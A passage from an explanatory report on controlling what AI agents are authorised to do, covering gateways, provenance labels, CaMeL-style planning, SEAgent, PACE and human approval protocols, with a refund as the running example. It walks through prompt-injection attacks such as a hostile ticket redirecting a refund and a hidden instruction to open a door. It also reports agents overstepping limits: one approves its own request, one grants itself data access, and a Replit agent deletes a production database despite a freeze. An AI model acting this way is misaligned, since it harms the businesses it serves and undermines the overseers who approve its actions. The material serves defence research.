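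Commey found that many published attacks on coding agents exploit the same weakness, which is that the policy checks the name the agent requests rather than the file it leads to. A policy may forbid reading `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, while the agent asks for `config.txt`, which is a link to it. ZTAC follows the link first and applies its rule to the real file. It must then ensure that nothing swaps the file before the broker opens it. In Commey's test, a program that the agent had left running replaced a folder with a link just after the check. The attack succeeded in all 10 attempts when ZTAC's two defences were switched off, and in none when either was active. One defence opens the file without following links, and the other stops programs from running after their request has ended.

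These gaps are hard to eliminate. While building ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of which were gaps between a name and what it referred to. In one of them, a reviewer approved a commit (a saved set of code changes) that corrected a typo, and the agent added a malicious file to it before using the approval.

A longer delay leaves more time for the facts to change. If the payment system is down overnight, the gateway might queue Maya's refund until morning. By then Maya could have lost her right to issue refunds, or the finance manager could have paid the customer by hand. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose recipient's details change before it is sent. The gateway should therefore decide again when it releases the refund, using current facts. There is still a brief gap between that decision and the payment. Only the payment system can close it, by checking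 the order and paying the refund as a single operation.

The tool can also change. An updated refund tool might start sending customer details to an outside analytics company but keep the same name and arguments, so the gateway's policy would still allow every call. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of its possible effects, including what data it may send and to whom, and that a change in behaviour trigger a new review. This relies on the description being accurate, whereas a container like AgentBound's could block the new address even if nobody had updated the description.

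### One gateway with many keys

A gateway that brokers credentials for every agent is a valuable target. An attacker who breaks into a machine with the payment key in an agent's settings gets that key, but one who breaks into the gateway may get the keys to the payment system, the customer database and the email service, and can switch off the checks on all of them. A mistake in a widely used connector would also affect every agent that depended on it.

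A gateway stores keys outside the agents. The usual alternative is to copy them into each agent's settings, but an agent that reads customers' complaints can follow instructions written in them, including an instruction to reveal a key. The gateway doesn't run a model, so text in a complaint can't make it reveal a key. It also gives the company one place to replace keys, cut off an agent or correct a policy.

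Neither the OBPE trials nor the ZTAC tests measured what happens after an attacker takes control of the checkpoint, because both designs assume it is trustworthy. Anderson's advice to keep the mechanism small enough to test completely is the best guide available. ZTAC's trusted code is 3,164 lines, not counting the libraries and operating system it relies on, and Commey still found eight flaws in it. A commercial gateway with connectors for dozens of services would be much harder to verify.

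Enforcement usually takes far less time than a model needs to produce the next call. A ZTAC request that does no work takes 4.0 milliseconds, most of it spent saving a record that prevents the same request from being used twice. Capacity is a tighter limit, because the broker handles one request at a time and reached only about 300 small file reads a second. If many agents shared it, one slow program would hold up all the others. Commey intends each agent session to have its own broker, which avoids the queue and limits what a compromised broker can reach. Mellafe Zuvic designed ScopeGate to run inside an application, beside it on the same machine or in a central gateway, but the tests covered only the first arrangement.

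A company can also limit what the keys can do. The gateway's payment key could allow refunds but not changes to payout accounts, and the payment system could enforce its own cap on the daily total. With token exchange, the gateway could obtain a short-lived token for each call instead of storing a permanent key. This shifts some of the risk to the authorisation server, which most companies already have to protect.

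Maya's company would probably be safer with a small gateway used only for payments, with a restricted key and limits in the payment system behind it, than with a payment key in every agent or one gateway for everything. Automated refunds would still stop whenever the gateway failed, so the company needs a way for Maya to issue the £40 refund by hand.

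## Can authorisation hold when the agent reads hostile text?

The gateway refused a £400 refund because the amount was above Maya's limit. An attacker can make a less conspicuous request. Suppose someone breaks into the customer's email account and adds a message to the ticket for order 4417, saying the bank has cancelled the old card and giving a new card number. The refund agent reads the ticket and proposes a £40 refund to the attacker's card.

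One response to prompt injection is to train or instruct the model to ignore such messages. Another is to treat it as an authorisation problem, which means assuming that the model may follow the message and checking whether its author has authority to choose the card that receives the refund. The agent is a confused deputy because it has the right to issue refunds, and someone without that right has supplied the destination.

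### Three checks on one refund

A policy that allowed only the original card would block this call. But banks cancel cards, so a shop needs some way to pay a replacement card. Suppose the policy instead accepts any valid card number, as long as the order and amount match Maya's request.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `issue_refund` with the agent's list of permitted tools | pass |
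| Argument values | order 4417, £40 and a valid card number with the policy | pass |
| Origin of the card number | the ticket with the sources allowed to choose a card | fail |

The third check needs information that isn't in the call. A card number looks the same whether Maya typed it or the agent copied it from the ticket, so the system has to keep a record of where each value came from, called provenance. ToolFence used provenance to tie each sensitive argument to an approved source.

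A provenance check that accepts any value found in an earlier tool result is easy to satisfy. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) tested such a check in one scenario where a contact record paired a trusted name with an email address from an outsider. The check accepted the address because it was in the record, but a check that labelled each field separately rejected it. The ticket is also a tool result, so the attacker's card would pass the first check too.

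The stricter check also refuses an honest customer whose bank really has cancelled a card. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' work, separates evidence that supports a decision from material that merely influenced it. The customer's message is a good reason to look into the card, but the payment should wait until a more reliable source confirms the number.

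### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Some attacks don't need an unusual value in any single call. The refund agent is allowed to read tickets, read customer records and email customers as part of its normal work. A hostile ticket could lead it to look up another customer's address and include it in its reply.

The leak requires private data to expose, untrusted content through which the attacker can steer the agent, and an outward channel to carry the data out of the company. The refund agent needs all three to do its job. Filtering tool replies reduces the private data it holds, but it still has to know something about the customer it is writing to.

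*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an old problem on Android phones. One app can read the user's email credentials but can't use the internet, and another can use the internet but can't read the credentials. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the two together can steal them. Ji and colleagues also ran InjecAgent, a benchmark that includes attacks that make the agent collect private data and email it out. These attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence in 43–46% of cases, depending on the kind of data.

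A checkpoint will miss this if it evaluates each call separately, so it needs a record of earlier calls. Bounded Agents, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. But a rule such as "no email after reading a customer record" would also stop the agent from emailing the customer about the refund. A more precise rule has to depend on where the data from the record goes.

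### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs use it. Chinaei's paper draws on a model Dorothy Denning published in 1976. An integrity label records how far the system trusts the data's source, and a confidentiality label records who may read the data. The system also needs a rule for combining labels and a check at each point where data leaves the system or triggers an action.

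Chinaei's own system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), has five levels of trust:

`tool description < untrusted tool < trusted tool < user < system instructions`

Tool descriptions come last because an outside supplier can change them. When data from several sources is combined, the result gets the lowest level among them:

`trust(result) = min(trust of every input)`

Here is how one label moves through two calls:

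1. The agent calls `read_ticket`. Anyone can email the company, so the ticket gets the label "untrusted tool".
2. The agent calls `summarise_case`, which combines the ticket with the order record. The order record is at the level "trusted tool", so the summary gets min(untrusted tool, trusted tool), which is "untrusted tool".

The agent then proposes a refund to the card number in the summary. ARM blocks the refund because its default threshold is "trusted tool". A check of only the last tool would have accepted the number, because the company's own software wrote the summary.

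This rule also makes the £40 in the summary untrusted, even though it came from the order database. The agent can issue a legitimate refund only if it takes the amount directly from the database or if the summary tool labels each field separately.

Confidentiality labels combine in a similar way, with only the readers that all the inputs share:

`readers(result) = readers(first input) ∩ readers(second input)`

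If staff and customer A may read one record, and staff and customer B may read another, only staff may read a message that draws on both. The check then stops the agent from emailing that message to either customer.

Labels work well when ordinary code moves the data, but a language model processes everything it has read as one text. Strictly speaking, every call it proposes after reading the ticket depends on the ticket. Labelling all those calls untrusted would stop most useful work.

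### CaMeL's separate plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published with Google DeepMind in 2025, keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts specific facts from it. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers.

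If Maya asks for an ordinary refund, the plan takes the card from the order record and the attacker's message has no effect on it. If she asks the agent to use whichever card the customer named, the plan might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(4417)
card = ask_quarantined_model("Which card number?", ticket)
issue_refund(order=4417, amount=40.00, to=card)
```

The message can change the value of `card`, but it can't add a step. Before the refund, a policy written as a Python function inspects the arguments and their labels. If the policy requires the card to come from a trusted source, it refuses the call.

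The policy matters as much as the separation. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let her daughter in, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker had added text to that message with a different ID. CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the wrong person access. Their account mentions no policy on where the ID came from. Such a policy would have stopped the attacker, but also locked out the daughter, because her ID was in the same message.

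Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the four groups of AgentDojo tasks from its original evaluation. They included no attacks, so every task that CaMeL blocked was legitimate. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, though a stronger model would probably do better. CaMeL's policies blocked 17 more, which the team's own variant also blocked. The variant completed the last nine, but CaMeL didn't, mostly because of rules about who could read a document.

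For results under attack, the best available comparison comes from the developers of a competing system. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran both systems on AgentDojo with three models. The attack figures are for whichever group of attacks worked best:

| Model | Measure | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attack success | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| | Utility | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
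| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attack success | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| | Utility | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attack success | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| | Utility | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

The 28% and 36% for CaMeL are surprisingly high for a design in which hostile text can't add steps. Attacks that changed only a value not covered by any policy could explain part of these figures. An independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on them.

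CaMeL did worst on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks in changing environments. It completed none of the tasks with two of the models and 3.75% with the third, compared with 63–75% for undefended agents. A plan written before the agent reads anything probably works poorly for such tasks.

Using Python also weakens what CaMeL can guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that while a Python program runs, values can change type and errors can change which code runs next, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

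CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they don't naturally express rules about a whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues' variant, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every state the job could pass through, then uses a program called a model checker to test rules such as these on every path:

`always: if the agent issues a refund, the card comes from a trusted source`

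`always: if the agent opens a ticket, it eventually resolves or escalates it`

If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that went beyond CaMeL's, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can enforce those rules, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would break them.

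### SEAgent's paths

In SEAgent, Ji and colleagues keep a single model for planning and accept that hostile text may affect everything the model does after reading it. The system blocks sensitive tools once such text has reached the agent.

SEAgent draws a graph of each job, with users, agents, tools and databases as points and the movement of information as arrows. Each tool has fixed labels for what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive that is, and whether its results are private or unfiltered. One of SEAgent's rules amounts to this:

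```
deny if   an external tool with unfiltered results
  leads, by any path, to
          a tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity
```

In the attack on order 4417, the path runs from the ticket to the refund agent to `issue_refund`, so SEAgent refuses the refund. A second rule blocks email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data, which would stop the agent from leaking the address by email.

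These rules also work across several agents. In one demonstration, a third-party web-browsing agent contained hidden instructions to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent was trustworthy and had permission to open the door, but SEAgent blocked the call because the path began at an unverified agent.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.1% to 0%. It also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, including a version that put hostile text in a database the agent consulted. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks in that version succeeded.

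But the rule above would also refuse Maya's legitimate refund if the agent had read the ticket first. The company could label tickets as trusted, but that would let the attacker's message through. It could instead write a narrower rule about the refund's arguments. Many AgentDojo tasks also require the agent to act on text it has read, so the 0% would be more informative alongside the share of tasks that SEAgent let agents finish.

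Ji and colleagues also measured usefulness on the API-Bank benchmark. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. The 5.1% was only two tasks, and in both the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would unblock the two tasks but remove the protection against hostile text on its pages.

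SEAgent clears its graph and the agent's memory after each exchange with the user, because otherwise one web search would restrict everything that followed. A separate model then picks out earlier material that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores that material with its arrows. With this memory switched on, the agent got 68.3% of API-Bank's tool calls right, against 73.0% for an undefended agent. Ji and colleagues also measured speed and success with several agents working together, but they switched the rules off for that test, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt such a team.

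When no rule matches a call, SEAgent allows it, whereas OBPE, the gateway design described earlier, denies it. A company using SEAgent therefore depends on having thought of every dangerous path.

### PACE's two questions about each call

PACE asks where a call's values came from and whether the user authorised its effects. For the refund to the attacker's card, it would work like this:

1. PACE freezes the call's values and compares them with its record of values from earlier calls. The card number matches the ticket.
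2. It searches its graph for a path from untrusted or private data to a harmful effect. The ticket, the card number and the refund form such a path. PACE then finds the cheapest way to break it, either by changing an argument or by blocking the call.
3. It compares the refund's effects with permissions derived from Maya's authenticated request. They don't include a new card.
4. It produces two certificates, one for the path and one for the effects. A separate verifier recomputes both from the stored evidence.
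5. It carries out the decision and adds the result to the graph for the next call.

Li and colleagues prove that a certified version, in which a call must pass both checks, blocks every harmful path in the graph. Their experiments test a looser version, which can allow a call that the path check would block if the authority check approves it. It can also repair a call without rechecking it. The results below therefore don't test the full guarantee.

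An experiment with parts of PACE switched off shows why Li and colleagues loosened it. These are the results with Qwen on 198 AgentDojo cases:

| Checks in use | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Full tested version | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The path check blocked nearly everything, including the attacks. The authority check was just as safe here and far more useful. On a benchmark of personal assistants, 31.0% of attacks succeeded with the path check alone, and none did with the authority check alone. Comparing each call with what the user asked for seems to provide most of PACE's protection, which benefits companies that already write narrow grants. Provenance matters more when the grant is loose, as with a policy that accepts any valid card.

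PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and tied for lowest in 14. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded on a harder version of InjecAgent, down from 50.5% with no defence.

On the full benchmarks, PACE reduced utility by at most three percentage points, but in the smaller experiment it reduced utility on the AgentDyn cases from 66.7% to 33.3%. In those cases, PACE never changed an argument. It blocked the whole call whenever the path check found something to cut and that result was not overridden.

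### Attackers who adapt

Benchmark attacks are usually fixed texts written without a particular defence in mind. A real attacker can study the defence and try again. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which such attackers got past trained detectors and language models that guard other models. Persuasive text is less likely to work against rules in ordinary code, but an attacker can still look for a path or value the rules don't cover.

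SEAgent's threat model includes an attacker who knows the whole design, but its evaluation uses existing benchmark attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL's tasks without attacks, and the AgentDojo comparison in *PACE* used AgentDojo's own attacks.

Li and colleagues tested PACE against an adaptive attacker. A model repeatedly rewrote the hostile text using feedback about the agent's calls and PACE's decisions, with up to 50 attempts for each of 30 cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

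The choice of cases also limits the result. All 30 involved an action outside the user's authority, which PACE's authority check should refuse however the attacker words the text. An audit of AgentDojo's 629 combinations of task and attack found 375 of this kind. In the other 254, the authorisation rule alone would not have refused what the attacker wanted. The adaptive test included none of those 254 and no banking tasks, and it used only one model, Qwen. The test therefore supports the claim that clever wording can't widen a grant, but it doesn't show how well PACE resists an attacker who stays within one.

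Much of this work is also very recent. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works, 17 of which had not been peer reviewed. The unreviewed works were concentrated in areas that include runtime enforcement and information-flow auditing, so Wang and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about those areas.

### What a refusal gives away

A refused call returns no protected data, but the refusal itself can reveal information. Suppose the refund agent asks for a customer's fraud file and the gateway replies that the file is restricted. The agent now knows that the file exists. If it mentions this in an email, it leaks that fact without having read the file. Ordinary labels don't catch the leak because no labelled data moved. Chinaei calls this kind of leak causality laundering.

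ARM treats the refusal as something that can affect what the agent does next, so it adds the refused call to its graph and draws an arrow from it to the agent's next call. If that call is the email, ARM refuses it too, even though nothing in the email came from the file.

ARM can't detect whether the refusal affected the model's next choice, so it treats that choice as affected. This will block some harmless calls. For example, the refund agent might read the next ticket after a refusal, and ARM would block that call. Under the published algorithm, this second refusal would count against the following call, so a single refusal could halt the session. The rule can also miss leaks, because an agent might mention the file several steps later.

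Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios, one for each of ARM's main features. ARM blocked all three, while a deliberately simple comparison system blocked none. No language model chose the calls in these tests, and Chinaei says the tests don't establish how often ARM would block legitimate work.

Uninformative refusals like OBPE's reduce this leakage, as long as the gateway gives the same reply when a file is missing. ScopeGate's test of explained refusals counted only unauthorised payments, so it doesn't show how much those refusals leak. Some leakage is still hard to avoid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can learn from PACE's refusals, and they give no limit on how much.

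### Where labels fail

The hardest case is text that changes the agent's decision without supplying any of the values in the tool call. For example, a customer writes a moving but false account of a broken kettle, and the agent decides to refund £40 to the original card. The order number came from Maya, and the amount and card came from the order database, so every label is clean even though the complaint caused the refund.

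CaMeL has a version of this problem. If a plan says "refund the order if the customer is entitled to it" and the quarantined model judges entitlement from the complaint, the complaint's author can choose between the two outcomes but can't produce a third. To catch this, the system would have to label the decision as well as the values, and then many ordinary refunds would count as untrusted. Chinaei considers complete tracking of such influence impractical because nobody can inspect the model's reasoning well enough.

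PACE can also fail to recognise private data that the model has rewritten. It detects exact copies and some standard encodings, but can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a secret split into pieces.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. A language model produces SEAgent's labels and people check them, but the labels can't change while the agent runs. ARM can distinguish a trusted name from an untrusted address in the same record only if whoever connects the tool labels the two fields separately. If someone labels the whole ticketing system as trusted, every check that depends on that label will accept the attacker's card.

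The monitor can't follow data inside opaque tools, and PACE's proof doesn't cover calls that a tool makes without reporting them. SEAgent assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier. Reviewing a tool before installing it helps only partly, because a reviewer who checks only the code would miss harmful instructions supplied with it. Li and colleagues describe two email add-ons with identical code, one with instructions to use a fixed template and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message.

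Most of these problems lead designers to use stricter labels, which block more legitimate work. One remedy is declassification, in which a trusted process raises a label after checking the data. For the new card, the company could ask the card issuer whether the number belongs to the same customer. If it does, the system could mark that number as trusted for this one refund and leave the rest of the ticket untrusted. Chinaei suggests recording each exception and tying it to a specific value. The process that grants the exception must also be outside the model's control, or the attacker's message could cause the agent to approve the card.

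## When should a person approve an action?

Some refunds need a person's decision. Suppose Maya's company now lets the refund agent issue refunds of up to £50 on its own, but the finance manager must approve each larger one. A customer returns a £180 coffee machine from order 4630. When Maya asks the agent to refund it, the gateway holds the call until the manager decides.

### What a "yes" can mean

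Agents ask people for several kinds of answer, and the requests can look alike on a screen:

| Request | Example | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one operation | Refund £180 on order 4630? | The agent can make that refund once |
| Widen a grant | Let the agent refund up to £200 this week? | The agent can make any refund within the new limit |
| Answer a question | Which of these two customers did you mean? | The agent picks between actions it could already take |

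Widening an agent's permissions needs the most care, because the person is approving calls the agent hasn't proposed yet. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that keeps such changes small. When the system denies a call, it shows the user which permission is missing, and the user can review a new permission before adding it. Permissions can overlap, though, so removing one doesn't always end the access it gave.

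Answering an agent's question shouldn't accidentally widen a grant. If the agent asks Maya "Is the £180 refund approved?" and she types "yes", the refund still isn't approved, because her limit is £50. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks whether a confidential draft may leave the company and accepts only "yes" or "no". Restricting the answer this way doesn't establish that the person answering has the right to release the draft.

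An agent's questions can also lead users to reveal information it should never have. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask its user for more information. NIST warned in August 2026 that an agent could use this feature to request a password or other sensitive information and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation this way, but a manipulated agent could still ask for a password in an ordinary chat message.

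### A sound approval for £180

The finance manager should see something like this:

```
Refund £180.00 for order 4630 (coffee machine)
To the Visa card ending 3021, which paid for the order
Requested by the refund agent, acting for Maya
Valid until 14:20, for one refund
```

The gateway fills in these details from the order database. If the agent wrote the description, a manipulated agent could describe a £1,800 refund as a £180 one.

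The approval covers only the values shown on the screen, so a different amount or card needs a new approval. It expires because the facts may change, and it can be used only once because the customer is owed one refund. The agent must not be able to give or edit the approval. In Commey's tests of ZTAC without its sandbox, the agent approved its own pending request.

An agent may try to bypass an approval even without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product developer Vivek Vuppala describes an assistant his team was testing that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

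Vuppala recommends that riskier approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check or a passkey (a credential that signs a request after its owner unlocks it). He also recommends that the system recheck, just before acting, that the approver still has authority and the user is still eligible. He writes as a practitioner, uses a hypothetical employee as his example, and reports no measurements of how well the design works.

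### How SUDP ties the approval to the refund

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, make the approval part of the mechanism that unlocks the payment key. For order 4630, the finance manager is the approver, the custodian holds the payment key, and the protocol would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the refund, with a placeholder where the payment key would go. The system turns the proposal into a standard description, *o*, which includes the order, amount, card, expiry time and number of uses.
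2. The custodian creates a random token, *r*, which works once and expires within minutes.
3. The manager's phone displays *o*. If the manager approves, the passkey signs the value β below.
4. The same use of the passkey produces a second key, which the phone sends to the custodian over an encrypted connection.
5. The custodian uses up *r*, recomputes β from the description it received and checks the signature.
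6. It uses the second key to unlock the payment key, makes the refund and returns only the result to the agent.

`β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))`

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins values together. The label marks the signature as an approval, so nobody can reuse it for another purpose. If the agent changes £180 to £1,800 after the manager approves, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. If an attacker resubmits the old approval, the custodian rejects it because it no longer holds *r*.

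The second key also protects the stored payment key. Someone who copies the custodian's disk gets only an encrypted version, but an attacker who controls the custodian while it makes a refund can read the decrypted payment key from memory.

Yu and colleagues prove that every operation the custodian performs has a matching approval, but the proof holds only if the description includes everything that affects the payment. If it left out the currency, the agent could get approval for £180 and then have the custodian pay 180 units of a more valuable currency. The phone must also display the whole description accurately, and the agent must not be able to add details afterwards.

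The SUDP protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call in a test that simulated the passkey in software. That figure excludes the time a person takes to approve the action, which will be far longer. Yu and colleagues leave the burden of asking people for approval to future work. Their protocol allows anything from a single-use approval to unlimited use until a deadline, so a company still has to decide how often to ask.

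### How often people say yes

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the company's agents make 400 calls a day and the gateway holds one in ten:

`400 calls × 0.1 = 40 decisions a day`

A manager who receives 40 approval requests in an eight-hour day has one to decide every 12 minutes on average. If each takes two minutes to check properly, the manager spends 80 minutes a day on them.

NIST warns that frequent approval requests cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this with attacks that send someone login requests until they accept one without thinking.

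The largest published figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of permission prompts that users accept at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These percentages alone don't show carelessness, because most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. Studies that include actions people should refuse are more informative:

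| People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Permission prompts approved, of all kinds | 97% |
| 1,053 paid professional testers | Approved one clearly dangerous command | 86.4% |
| 34 people from outside the software industry | Approvals of actions beyond the assigned task | 40.3% |

In the second study, which Anthropic commissioned, testers worked on a coding task and the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is good evidence that people pay less attention as they see more prompts. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers.

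The last row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. They refused much more often than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the session was short, the prompts used plain language and so many of the actions were questionable. Approval also varied with the action. Of the 34 people asked about every action, 30 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

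Yan's participants weren't stricter when they saw fewer prompts. In another group, a model allowed eight routine actions and people reviewed the other ten. That group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. Fatigue is probably only part of the problem, since some unrequested actions look helpful.

### Asking only about serious consequences

A company could let agents read orders and draft replies freely, and require a person's approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo. Claude Code similarly allows edits inside a project without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners already care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. The approach fits how they think about permissions, but the study didn't test whether it prevents harm.

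Someone has to decide which actions are serious. Yan had a language model sort tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated a rule forbidding each type of action. With the model's labels, the rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Asking a person whenever the model was unsure reduced this to 11%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate may be lower on an ordinary set.

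Yan's model also labels a tool regardless of the values in a call, so a £4 refund and a £4,000 refund get the same label. A rule based on the amount fixes that, but an agent could split £180 into four refunds of £45 and issue them without the finance manager's approval. The limit should therefore apply to the total refunded on an order.

### Approving a whole plan

The manager could instead review a list of the day's large refunds and approve them together. SUDP supports this by having one signature cover an ordered list of operations. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue.

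People seem to read plans more closely than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. But a developer may reject a plan because another approach would be faster, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans users caught.

The main weakness is that an agent often can't write a complete plan before it starts, as with Maya's earlier request about the broken kettle. The manager can either approve a vague plan and let the agent fill in the details later, or approve only exact operations and give another approval every time the plan changes.

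### Rules that people can reuse

Reusable rules let people decide once about many future actions. Yan asked a third group of 35 people to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. After statistical adjustment, people who used the rules also blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than people who approved every action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

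The rules allowed only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and participants approved the other 133 when the system asked them. The study doesn't establish why they were more lenient, but they may have assumed that a request which had passed their rules was safe. Yan also recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so another study should repeat the comparison.

Developers write overly broad rules too. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules covered tools that can run almost any code. Under the intersection rule, the company's limits would still apply to whatever a user's rules allow.

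### Letting a model decide when to ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between constant requests and automated decisions they can't inspect. Permission assistants try to avoid constant requests by predicting what a person would decide.

Janus, which Brigham and colleagues published in 2026, first applies the user's saved rules. Zhou and Zhang explain that any call those rules don't approve goes to an assistant, which can consult the user. The assistant can also turn one decision into a broader rule, but in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit the next. If the finance manager approves a £180 refund for a returned coffee machine, Janus shouldn't create a rule that approves every £180 refund.

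*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025) describes an assistant that predicts people's decisions about sharing data, and reports that it can substantially reduce the number of decisions they make themselves. The assistant still needs a way to consult people when it is unsure, and they need a way to correct it or withdraw a permission.

Claude Code's auto mode has the most extensive test results. A model reviews the riskier actions using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or tool results, which could contain hostile instructions. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%.

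It did less well on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. Anthropic found that the model usually recognised the danger but misread what the user had agreed to. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite a project's history. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

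Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and the comparison favors the model because many of the people were probably paying little attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. At Maya's company, a model could screen the 40 held calls and leave the manager four to examine, but it shouldn't approve refunds above £50 for the manager, because an attacker who fooled it would then gain the manager's authority.

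### What an approval proves

If the finance manager approves the £180 refund through SUDP, the company can show that the manager's passkey signed that order, amount and card. Unless someone tampered with the phone, the signature is strong evidence that the manager consented to what the screen displayed. It isn't evidence that the manager checked the return or made a good decision. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if someone approves it.

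People's sense of control is a poor guide to whether they are deciding well. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported high control, including those who let most of the unrequested actions through. If the company wants evidence that the customer returned the coffee machine, it needs a warehouse record.

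## What went wrong when agents had real access?

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks and mock systems. Agents have also done damage in live systems, and the published accounts show which controls were missing or failed.

An agent can misuse the access it was given or gain access that nobody granted. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer through the gateway, it misuses access that Maya's company granted. If it uses a flaw in the payment system to bypass the gateway and move money, it gains access without a grant. The two cases differ in whether the system's ordinary permission checks would allow the operation. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't count as a check, because no software enforces it.

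Narrower permissions reduce what an agent can misuse, but they limit access it was never granted only if every route to the protected system passes through a check. Each incident happened once, under one set of controls, so we can only infer what a different control would have prevented.

### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was about 12 days into an experiment building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent then deleted data from the production database, which the live application used.

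The agent was supposed to be working in the development environment, where mistakes affect only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted production data from that environment and wrote that this "should never be possible". But Replit's software allowed the deletion, so the agent misused access it had been granted. Lemkin's freeze and his rule about showing changes were only instructions to the model.

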